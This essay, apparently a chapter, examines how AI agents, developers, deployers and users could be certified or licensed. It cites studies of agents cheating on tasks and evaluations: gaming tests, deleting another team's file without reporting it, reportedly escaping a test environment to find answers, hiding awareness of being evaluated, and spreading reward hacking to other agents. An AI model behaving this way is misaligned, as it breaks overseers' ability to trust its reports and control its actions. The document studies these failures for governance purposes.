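One company's models don't all behave alike, so a regulator can't approve the company behind an agent and skip testing the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was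 still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Approving Google as a company would have covered both an agent that cheated in 8 percent of runs and one that cheated in 63 percent. The test used only 25 scenarios, so the difference between OpenAI's two models probably means little, but chance cannot explain the full range of results.

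A different test can give a different impression. AISI tested somewhat older models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each, and counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the task to reach the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.4 to 14.1 percent for three OpenAI models. From these figures, a certifier might conclude that the choice of model hardly matters. The two tests don't contradict each other, because they used different models and tasks, but a certificate should identify the test the agent passed.

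Cheating also affects the other results an examiner collects. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may seem to have an ability when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A certifier therefore has to secure its test environment against the agents it tests.

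Models also often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases. Examiners can't rely on a model to mention its suspicion. In earlier AISI tests cited in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Driving candidates also behave better with an examiner in the car, but examiners know roughly how people drive after the test, whereas they have no such history for a new model.

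### The same model with different instructions or software

Testing the model alone is not enough, because its behavior also depends on the rest of the configuration. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment at Dreadnode, a security company, that changed only the instructions. The researchers gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts for cheating. With ordinary instructions, the models cheated in 33.0 percent of attempts. When the instructions listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate dropped to 8.5 percent.

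Even with an average improvement that large, requiring a standard warning would not be enough for a certifier. Four models cheated more under instructions meant to stop them, and eight still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions. Models also changed how they cheated, searching the web for answers less and probing the test's own infrastructure more. A certifier would have to test each model with the exact instructions it will use at work.

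In the experiment, models given ordinary instructions passed 41.5 percent of tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Earlier audits of a similar kind had found far less cheating, and one by the US government found it in only 0.3 percent of logs. Certifiers who look only at an agent's score, without reading what it did, will probably miss most of the cheating.

The software around a model can matter as much as its instructions. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize results showing that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent in the standard setup. Both scores are valid, but customers who connect the model to their own software should not expect the higher one, and they would get no warning of this from a certificate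 that named only the model.

### Teams of agents

Companies also combine agents into teams, and a team can behave much worse than one agent working alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a manager split the work among eight programmers, who could not message each other. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times.

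In one job, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for software that caught at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. This was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Even if it never treated a healthy patient, the average cost would be

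(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

With a budget of $1,000 per patient, it could treat only 14 people, half of those with sepsis. The agents therefore had to choose between saving patients and saving money.

With all five models, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's software. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

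The second job was to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, attracting as many views as possible while keeping out misinformation. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A certifier could not have predicted the team's behavior from tests of the single agent, or even from the same team's behavior on the other job.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. The programmers mostly kept to their own parts. Teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. In a statistical analysis covering all five models, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to four after the researchers accounted for those three behaviors, suggesting that the behaviors explain 84 percent of it.

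That figure may be biased because another Claude model labeled the behaviors already knowing how each run had turned out, though it had to support each label with a quotation, which limits the problem. The explanation also worked less well for the news job, where only the results from Opus 4.7 consistently supported it.

Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anybody's work. This brought most teams close to the single agent's level, though the Opus 4.6 team was still eight points behind on the news job. An airline has to name a director of safety to get its certificate, and a certificate for a team of agents could reasonably require something similar.

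Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated.

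Agents that had seen an accepted cheat later cheated on a different problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A certified agent might therefore behave well for months, then start cheating after it reads an uncertified agent's work, even if nobody has changed its model, instructions or tools. Certifiers would need to test agents alongside badly behaved teammates, and companies would need to keep rejected cheats out of the records that other agents read.

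### When applicants pay for the seal

At least one voluntary standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, is already in use. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. To be certified, an applicant pays for an audit of its safeguards and for tests of the agent, which together cover areas such as security, privacy and reliability.

That arrangement is common, and it has gone wrong before. In the late 1990s, a certifier called TRUSTe began selling privacy seals to websites, which displayed them to reassure customers. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, investigated whether websites with the seal deserved more trust. The danger was adverse selection, in which the applicants most eager for a certificate are those who deserve it least. For example, a site that plans to send its customers a lot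 of junk mail may gain much more from a seal than a well-known shop, which gains little.

Seeing a seal should increase a customer's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Edelman checked this for about half a million popular websites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he served on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a unique email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

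| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sites with the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Sites without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

About 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones, so a customer who saw the seal should have become more suspicious.

TRUSTe's members often ran complex sites, which could fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or email forms, and sites with the seal were still more likely to fail. One could also object that TRUSTe never promised to police spyware or the volume of email, but Edelman answers that customers took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. A buyer could easily misread an autonomy certificate in the same way, by taking "Level 2" to mean that an agent is safe.

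TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even so, TRUSTe could have certified too many untrustworthy sites if those sites were more eager to apply. The risk would be greater if it relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves, as Edelman says it did.

TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict. It charged up to $7,999 a year for a seal and earned nothing from a site it refused. According to Edelman, it revoked two certifications in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and did not require any member to change anything in response.

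The membership seems to have deteriorated gradually. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4 percent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could exploit because customers were slow to notice the change. Certificates for agents could deteriorate in the same way, and Zhang and Xu's proposal would make them more attractive to untrustworthy applicants by adding guaranteed access to websites.

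The Better Business Bureau, which examined applicants more closely, had a better record. Only three of the 287 sites with its privacy seal were untrustworthy, although these numbers are too small to rule out chance. But its checks were slow, it issued only 631 certificates, and it eventually closed the program to new applicants. Thorough testing of AI agents could also be slow and produce few certificates, particularly if every new tool requires another examination.

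Edelman considers several remedies. Certifiers could guarantee their judgments, but he doubts that they would do so voluntarily. The law could make them liable when they negligently certify a bad site. It could also require them to publish complaints or submit to government oversight. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version of government oversight for AI, in which the government licenses competing private regulators and requires them to keep showing that their methods achieve the results it has set.

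Making certifiers liable for harm would probably help most with AI agents, because it would give them a reason to refuse a paying customer. It would work only if someone could establish which configuration the certifier had approved and which one caused the harm. Publishing complaints is cheaper, but many victims of a bad agent won't know that an agent was involved.

Gray Swan avoids adverse selection more simply, by testing new models without waiting for developers to apply and publishing every result. A developer with a bad model therefore can't avoid scrutiny by not applying. This works for models that anyone can buy, but it can't cover the thousands of private configurations that companies build from them, each with its own instructions and tools. A certifier could partly fill this gap by buying a certified agent's services under another name and testing it without warning. The developer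 could not prepare a special version for the test, and the agent would have somewhat less reason to suspect a test.

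## Approving the companies that build or deploy AI and the people who use it

A company can give an AI agent a new tool in an afternoon, so certificates for particular configurations could lapse faster than examiners issue them. Companies change more slowly, so some lawmakers and researchers want rules for the organizations that build or deploy AI. AI developers have also begun to vet some of their users.

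### Why regulate large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, should apply to the few large companies that develop them. The usual alternatives are rules based on a model's properties or its uses.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, is an example of a model-based rule. Its final version would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, at a cost of over $100 million. That month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasoned before answering and beat many larger ones at coding. It almost certainly fell below the threshold. A developer could also run dozens of small models as a team, and the bill would have counted each one separately.

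Even counting the operations is difficult. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the count includes computing used to generate training data or to repeat a training run that crashed. A rule that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would avoid the counting, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

Some risks come from a developer's conduct rather than a model's properties. A spy might steal a secret algorithm from a developer with poor security, or the developer might quietly abolish the committee that reviews its safety decisions. Rules about models or uses would miss these failures. Rules about uses would also require users to deal with faults they can't see, such as a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

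Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve each drug because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its products can become unsafe overnight if it is badly run. Frontier AI is more like banking because developers keep changing their systems and have to keep defending them against new attacks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Their proposal determines whom the rules cover but not what they require, which could range from disclosing certain information to obtaining something as demanding as a nuclear operating license. A covered company would therefore not necessarily hold any credential.

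They do show how disclosure could work without a definition of a "new model". The company would report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems, including systems it uses only internally. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

### Small firms, open models and uneven products

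A $1 billion threshold exempts startups from the paperwork, but a small firm can build something dangerous too. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects any expensive AI capability to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. If costs kept falling at that rate, a capability that cost $1 billion to develop would cost $1 million three years later, and hundreds of firms could afford it.

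Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this objection and admit they have no very good answer. They would still supervise the largest developers, because new dangers will probably appear there first. For everyone else, they suggest making hospitals, power grids and other vital systems harder to attack. They also consider restricting who may possess powerful models, but worry about the effect on personal liberty.

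Under the sample wording, a company that spent $2 billion in one year and $300 million in each of the next two would also drop out of the rules in the third year, even if millions of people still used its models. Lawmakers could fix this by covering a company as long as it offers a model it developed while above the threshold. Companies might also split their spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labor law already have tests for treating connected firms as one.

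Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are harder to supervise. Ball notes that people with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often cheaply, and that the developer usually can't monitor what they do. The developer also can't recall the copies. A supervisor would therefore have to do most of its checking before release, and should test the model with its safeguards removed. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change.

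A good company can also have a bad product, as the wide range of cheating rates among Google's models showed. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach allows for duties about individual models. A developer could, for example, have to publish an up-to-date description of how each of its public models should behave. But such a description only covers what the developer intends, so a regulator would still have to test each model.

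### Duties without a license in California

California passed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, with one threshold for the model and another for the company. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose corporate group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year is classed as "large" and has extra duties.

The choice of threshold matters a good deal, as four imaginary developers show:

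| Developer | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53's full duties | Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established company with a huge model, $10 billion in research spending and $20 billion in revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| New laboratory with a huge model that cost $300 million to train, $1.5 billion in research spending and almost no revenue | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
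| Technology giant that spends $3 billion on research but trains only smaller models | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Startup with one small, very capable model and $200 million in research spending | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The new laboratory would have some duties under SB 53. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

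SB 53 lets developers release a model without anyone's permission. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer but has no permit to suspend. The state has much more control over Waymo, which it barred from freeways within a week of the incidents on Route 101. A developer can also satisfy SB 53 with a weak safety plan, because no official has to decide whether the plan is good enough. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

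These laws would cover conduct like Cruise's silence about the dragged pedestrian, because they make it an offense to withhold certain facts. They would do less about a developer that honestly reported a serious risk and released the model anyway.

### Private certification in return for legal protection

Under Ball's proposal, a developer could volunteer for oversight by a private body, which would check whether the developer's precautions met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not bring tort claims (civil claims for damages) against the developer. The government would authorize and oversee several competing bodies, as in Hadfield and Clark's plan.

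The certifier might check how the developer screens training data for security weaknesses, watches for illicit requests and protects its models from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards. Ball also lists public disclosure and letting the government test models for national security risks. To get most of this evidence, a certifier would have to inspect the company itself, much as the FAA inspects an airline's training and maintenance.

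Competing certifiers might win customers by being lenient, as the privacy seals of the early internet suggest. Ball calls this a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. But the reward for certification, protection from lawsuits, makes the problem worse. It is most valuable to the developers whose models criminals misuse most, so they would be the most eager to apply.

The protection would also leave some victims without compensation. Suppose a fraudster uses a certified developer's agent to steal $50,000 from a retired couple. They could still sue the fraudster, but they would recover nothing if he could not be found or had no money left. The developer would also lose one of its reasons to look for misuse that the certifier had missed. A narrower protection, which a developer would forfeit by ignoring warnings about a particular customer, would preserve some of that incentive.

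### Does the United States license new models?

The federal government tests some models before the public can use them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give the center versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. The testing agreements support research and voluntary improvements.

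President Trump added another process on June 2 with the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told agencies to create a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

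Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that this forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Brennan Center (2026) described the controls as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a company that can't tell which of its users are foreign may have to block everyone. Moon's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored access for selected organizations in late June.

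OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked for the limited release. Officials approved a broad launch in July, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites. The center, a liberal think tank very critical of the administration, concludes that the government now has a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only".

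That slightly overstates the law. A writer for Just Security pointed out that a compulsory system would need authority from Congress, which the order doesn't invoke. OpenAI's compliance also doesn't prove that it had no choice. But the company had just seen a competitor lose access to its own market, and would have been foolish to ignore the request. For the largest American developers, the practical effect was close to a license for at least part of the summer.

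If this is a license, it lacks much of what makes a license useful. An applicant for a type certificate can read the rules in advance, and an airline that loses its certificate can appeal to the NTSB. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished its framework for reviewing AI models in August but had not published it. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (2026) that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered. Officials later declined to give a nonprofit key documents it had sued for, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

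There are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn what the government considers possible. As a compromise, Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI framework* suggests that the government keep the tests classified but publish a simple screen developers can use to check whether they face a review.

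Secrecy also favors established companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that large companies have read the framework while open-source developers were mostly left out. The framework also does little about models that are already public. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it explicitly does not restrict open models after their release and relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government. Chinese developers have little reason to care about their standing with the US government.

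### Garfield, a law firm that works through AI

Rules for developers can't cover everything other companies do with the developers' models. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law to provide legal services through AI. The SRA described it as the first firm of its kind.

Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Suppose a customer owes a plumber £4,000 for a new boiler. The plumber uploads the contract and the invoice, and Garfield charges £2 to draft a polite reminder. If the customer still doesn't pay, Garfield can write a formal letter threatening legal action, then prepare the court claim and the documents for a hearing.

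The SRA talked to Garfield's owners about whether the firm could meet the rules that apply to any law firm, rather than examining the AI as if it were a law student. It asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and manage hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes generate.

The authorization set two important limits on the AI. Garfield must get the client's approval before taking any step, and it may not propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing court decisions. The second limit was a sensible precaution. A month later, the High Court in London dealt with an £89 million claim in which the lawyers had cited 18 nonexistent cases.

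Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces and can lose their individual licenses. The firm must carry professional insurance, as other law firms do, so a client who loses money through its negligence has somebody to claim from. Doctronic's patients in Utah had much less certain protection.

Safety here depends on two people who catch different mistakes. The plumber knows whether the customer owes her £4,000, but she probably can't tell whether the claim makes the right legal argument. A solicitor can judge the argument but has no first-hand knowledge of the boiler job. Both of their checks are credited human actions under the NRC's test.

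The solicitor's part is difficult to sustain at Garfield's prices. If a solicitor's time costs £200 an hour, £2 pays for 36 seconds. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, checked every document at first but expected to move to sampling. Suppose he later read one letter in 20, and 1 percent of letters contained a serious error. Of the 100 faulty letters in every 10,000, he would find about five, and the other 95 would go out. Sampling could still reveal a repeated fault, which he could then fix in future letters.

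The limit on the size of the debt keeps most mistakes fairly small for the client. But the person being sued is not a client and has not approved anything. If Garfield sends the claim to an old address, that person may lose without knowing about the case, and the judgment can damage their credit record for six years. A regulator that focuses on service to clients when authorizing a firm should also consider errors like this, since clients may never complain about them.

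### What European deployers must do

The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies that use AI but does not require them to apply for permission. Its strictest rules for organizations that deploy AI ("deployers") cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must stop using the system and alert the developer and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. Employers must tell their workers before using such a system on them. Public bodies, banks that assess credit and some insurers must also consider the effects on people's fundamental rights before using one.

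The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. No official examines these people, just as none would examine the FAA's proposed drone coordinators. An employer might appoint a recruiter who has watched a one-hour video, and nobody would question the choice until something went wrong. A large company can then be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

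The Act originally scheduled these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A separate duty to give staff sufficient "AI literacy" took effect in February 2025, though the Commission proposed relaxing that too.

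Garfield would probably avoid most of the high-risk duties if it worked in the EU. The Act's high-risk list covers AI that helps judges interpret the law, but not ordinary debt collection by a law firm. England checked Garfield more closely because it regulates firms that conduct litigation, whatever tools they use. The EU's approach covers many more companies, including employers that have never needed a license, but it requires far less checking in advance.

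Duties on deployers can also apply too broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs and services. A firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. So might a manager who used a chatbot to draft the job description. The EU's list of high-risk uses is narrower and exempts some systems that only do minor preparatory work, so a manager who did the same there would be less likely to face similar duties.

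### Restricted access for vetted users

Most people can use an AI system without showing that they are honest or competent. AI developers recently created the main exceptions. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organizations have to apply for Mythos, the version without those safeguards, and that only those in security or the life sciences can do so.

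An agent that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or help a criminal break in. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company therefore blocks most cybersecurity work on its public models and relaxes the blocks for professionals it has vetted. A summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), describes three tiers, with stricter checks and fewer blocks at the higher ones.

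OpenAI has similar programs for biology. Their requirements appear in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Biology Research* and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

| Program | Who can apply | What the company checks | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Security teams and individual researchers who do defensive work | Identity and security controls | Cyberattacks |
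| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Organizations that test systems by attacking them | Identity and security controls, more strictly | Cyberattacks |
| OpenAI's trusted access for biology | Research organizations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply and a purpose that fits the institution's mission | Harmful biological work |
| OpenAI's special access for life sciences | Selected institutions that already have a service agreement | Governance, biosafety and security | Harmful biological work |

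Anthropic has a third cybersecurity tier, called Specialized Access. It has also opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in American government, according to *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a biology access program that the company was developing with the US government because its Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development.

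Vetting blocks many honest people for each attacker it stops, even if it works well. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 100 of them are attackers. If the checks stop 95 percent of the attackers and wrongly reject 10 percent of everyone else, the company turns away 9,990 honest applicants, about 105 for each attacker it stops, and five attackers still get through. Rejecting that many honest people may be justified if an attacker could shut down a hospital, but most of them would be people without a well-known employer, such as independent researchers or scientists at small universities.

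A thief can also steal an approved user's account. Anthropic therefore requires people with Defense Access to switch to phishing-resistant logins by December 15, 2026, and to stop using API keys, long passwords that let software connect to a model. A stolen key works for anyone who has it. Participants must also let the company retain their data, which would help investigators trace misuse that vetting failed to prevent.

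These programs are private, so the developer decides whom to trust. It has a commercial interest in approving large customers, and a rejected applicant has no regulator to appeal to. The programs also depend on the developer hosting the model. Nobody has to apply for access to an open-weight model with similar abilities, so vetting gives defenders extra time mainly while closed models are more capable.

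### Should users need an "AI driver's license"?

Vetting establishes that a security company is real and has a good reason to attack its client's computers, but not that the employee in charge will direct the agent competently. An honest, properly vetted employee could mistype one digit of the address, and an agent without the usual blocks might then break into a stranger's server.

A competence test has the opposite weakness, because a skilled criminal would pass it. Regulators sometimes require both vetting and training, as the FAA proposes for drone coordinators. AI companies have focused on preventing misuse, which makes sense for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the worst harm is likely to be deliberate.

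Proposals for an "AI driver's license" focus on competence, usually through a short course and a test on how AI systems work, when they produce false information and which private data to keep out of them. German training companies already sell a "KI-Führerschein", or AI driver's license, and Europe's AI literacy duty has given employers a reason to buy it. Nobody needs the license to use a chatbot, just as nobody needed the European Computer Driving Licence, a popular certificate in office software that began in the 1990s, to use a computer.

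A compulsory license would be hard to justify for most users. An untrained driver can kill a stranger within minutes, while someone who uses AI badly to plan a holiday mainly harms their own trip. Any licensing test would also soon be out of date. A course from 2023 would have taught people to phrase requests carefully and check each answer, but the user of a modern agent may see only a finished report and a request for approval. Requiring hundreds of millions of people to pass an exam before using a general tool would also raise the concern about liberty that Ball and Ramakrishnan have about restricting possession.

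When an agent does the work, how much the user still has to do depends on the task. A robotaxi passenger only chooses a destination, and someone who asks an agent to cancel a subscription does little more. But a user who lets an agent manage a company's accounts has to decide what it may access or change, notice when its results look wrong and know how to stop it. None of this requires knowing how a language model works. The bookkeeper who approved the forged bank details in the invoice example needed to know how payment fraud works, and a general AI course might not have helped her.

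If an agent needs a competent user to be safe, it would be better to test that person on the job. An employer could add false invoices to the bookkeeper's ordinary queue, as airports add images of fake weapons to the X-rays that screeners examine. If she caught 30 in a row, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on her miss rate at about 10%, provided the false invoices were as hard to spot as real fraud. This wouldn't prove that her approval makes the agent safe, but it would be much better evidence than a certificate from a course. The employer could repeat the test whenever the agent's tools changed, or when she had approved so many correct payments that she might have stopped reading them.
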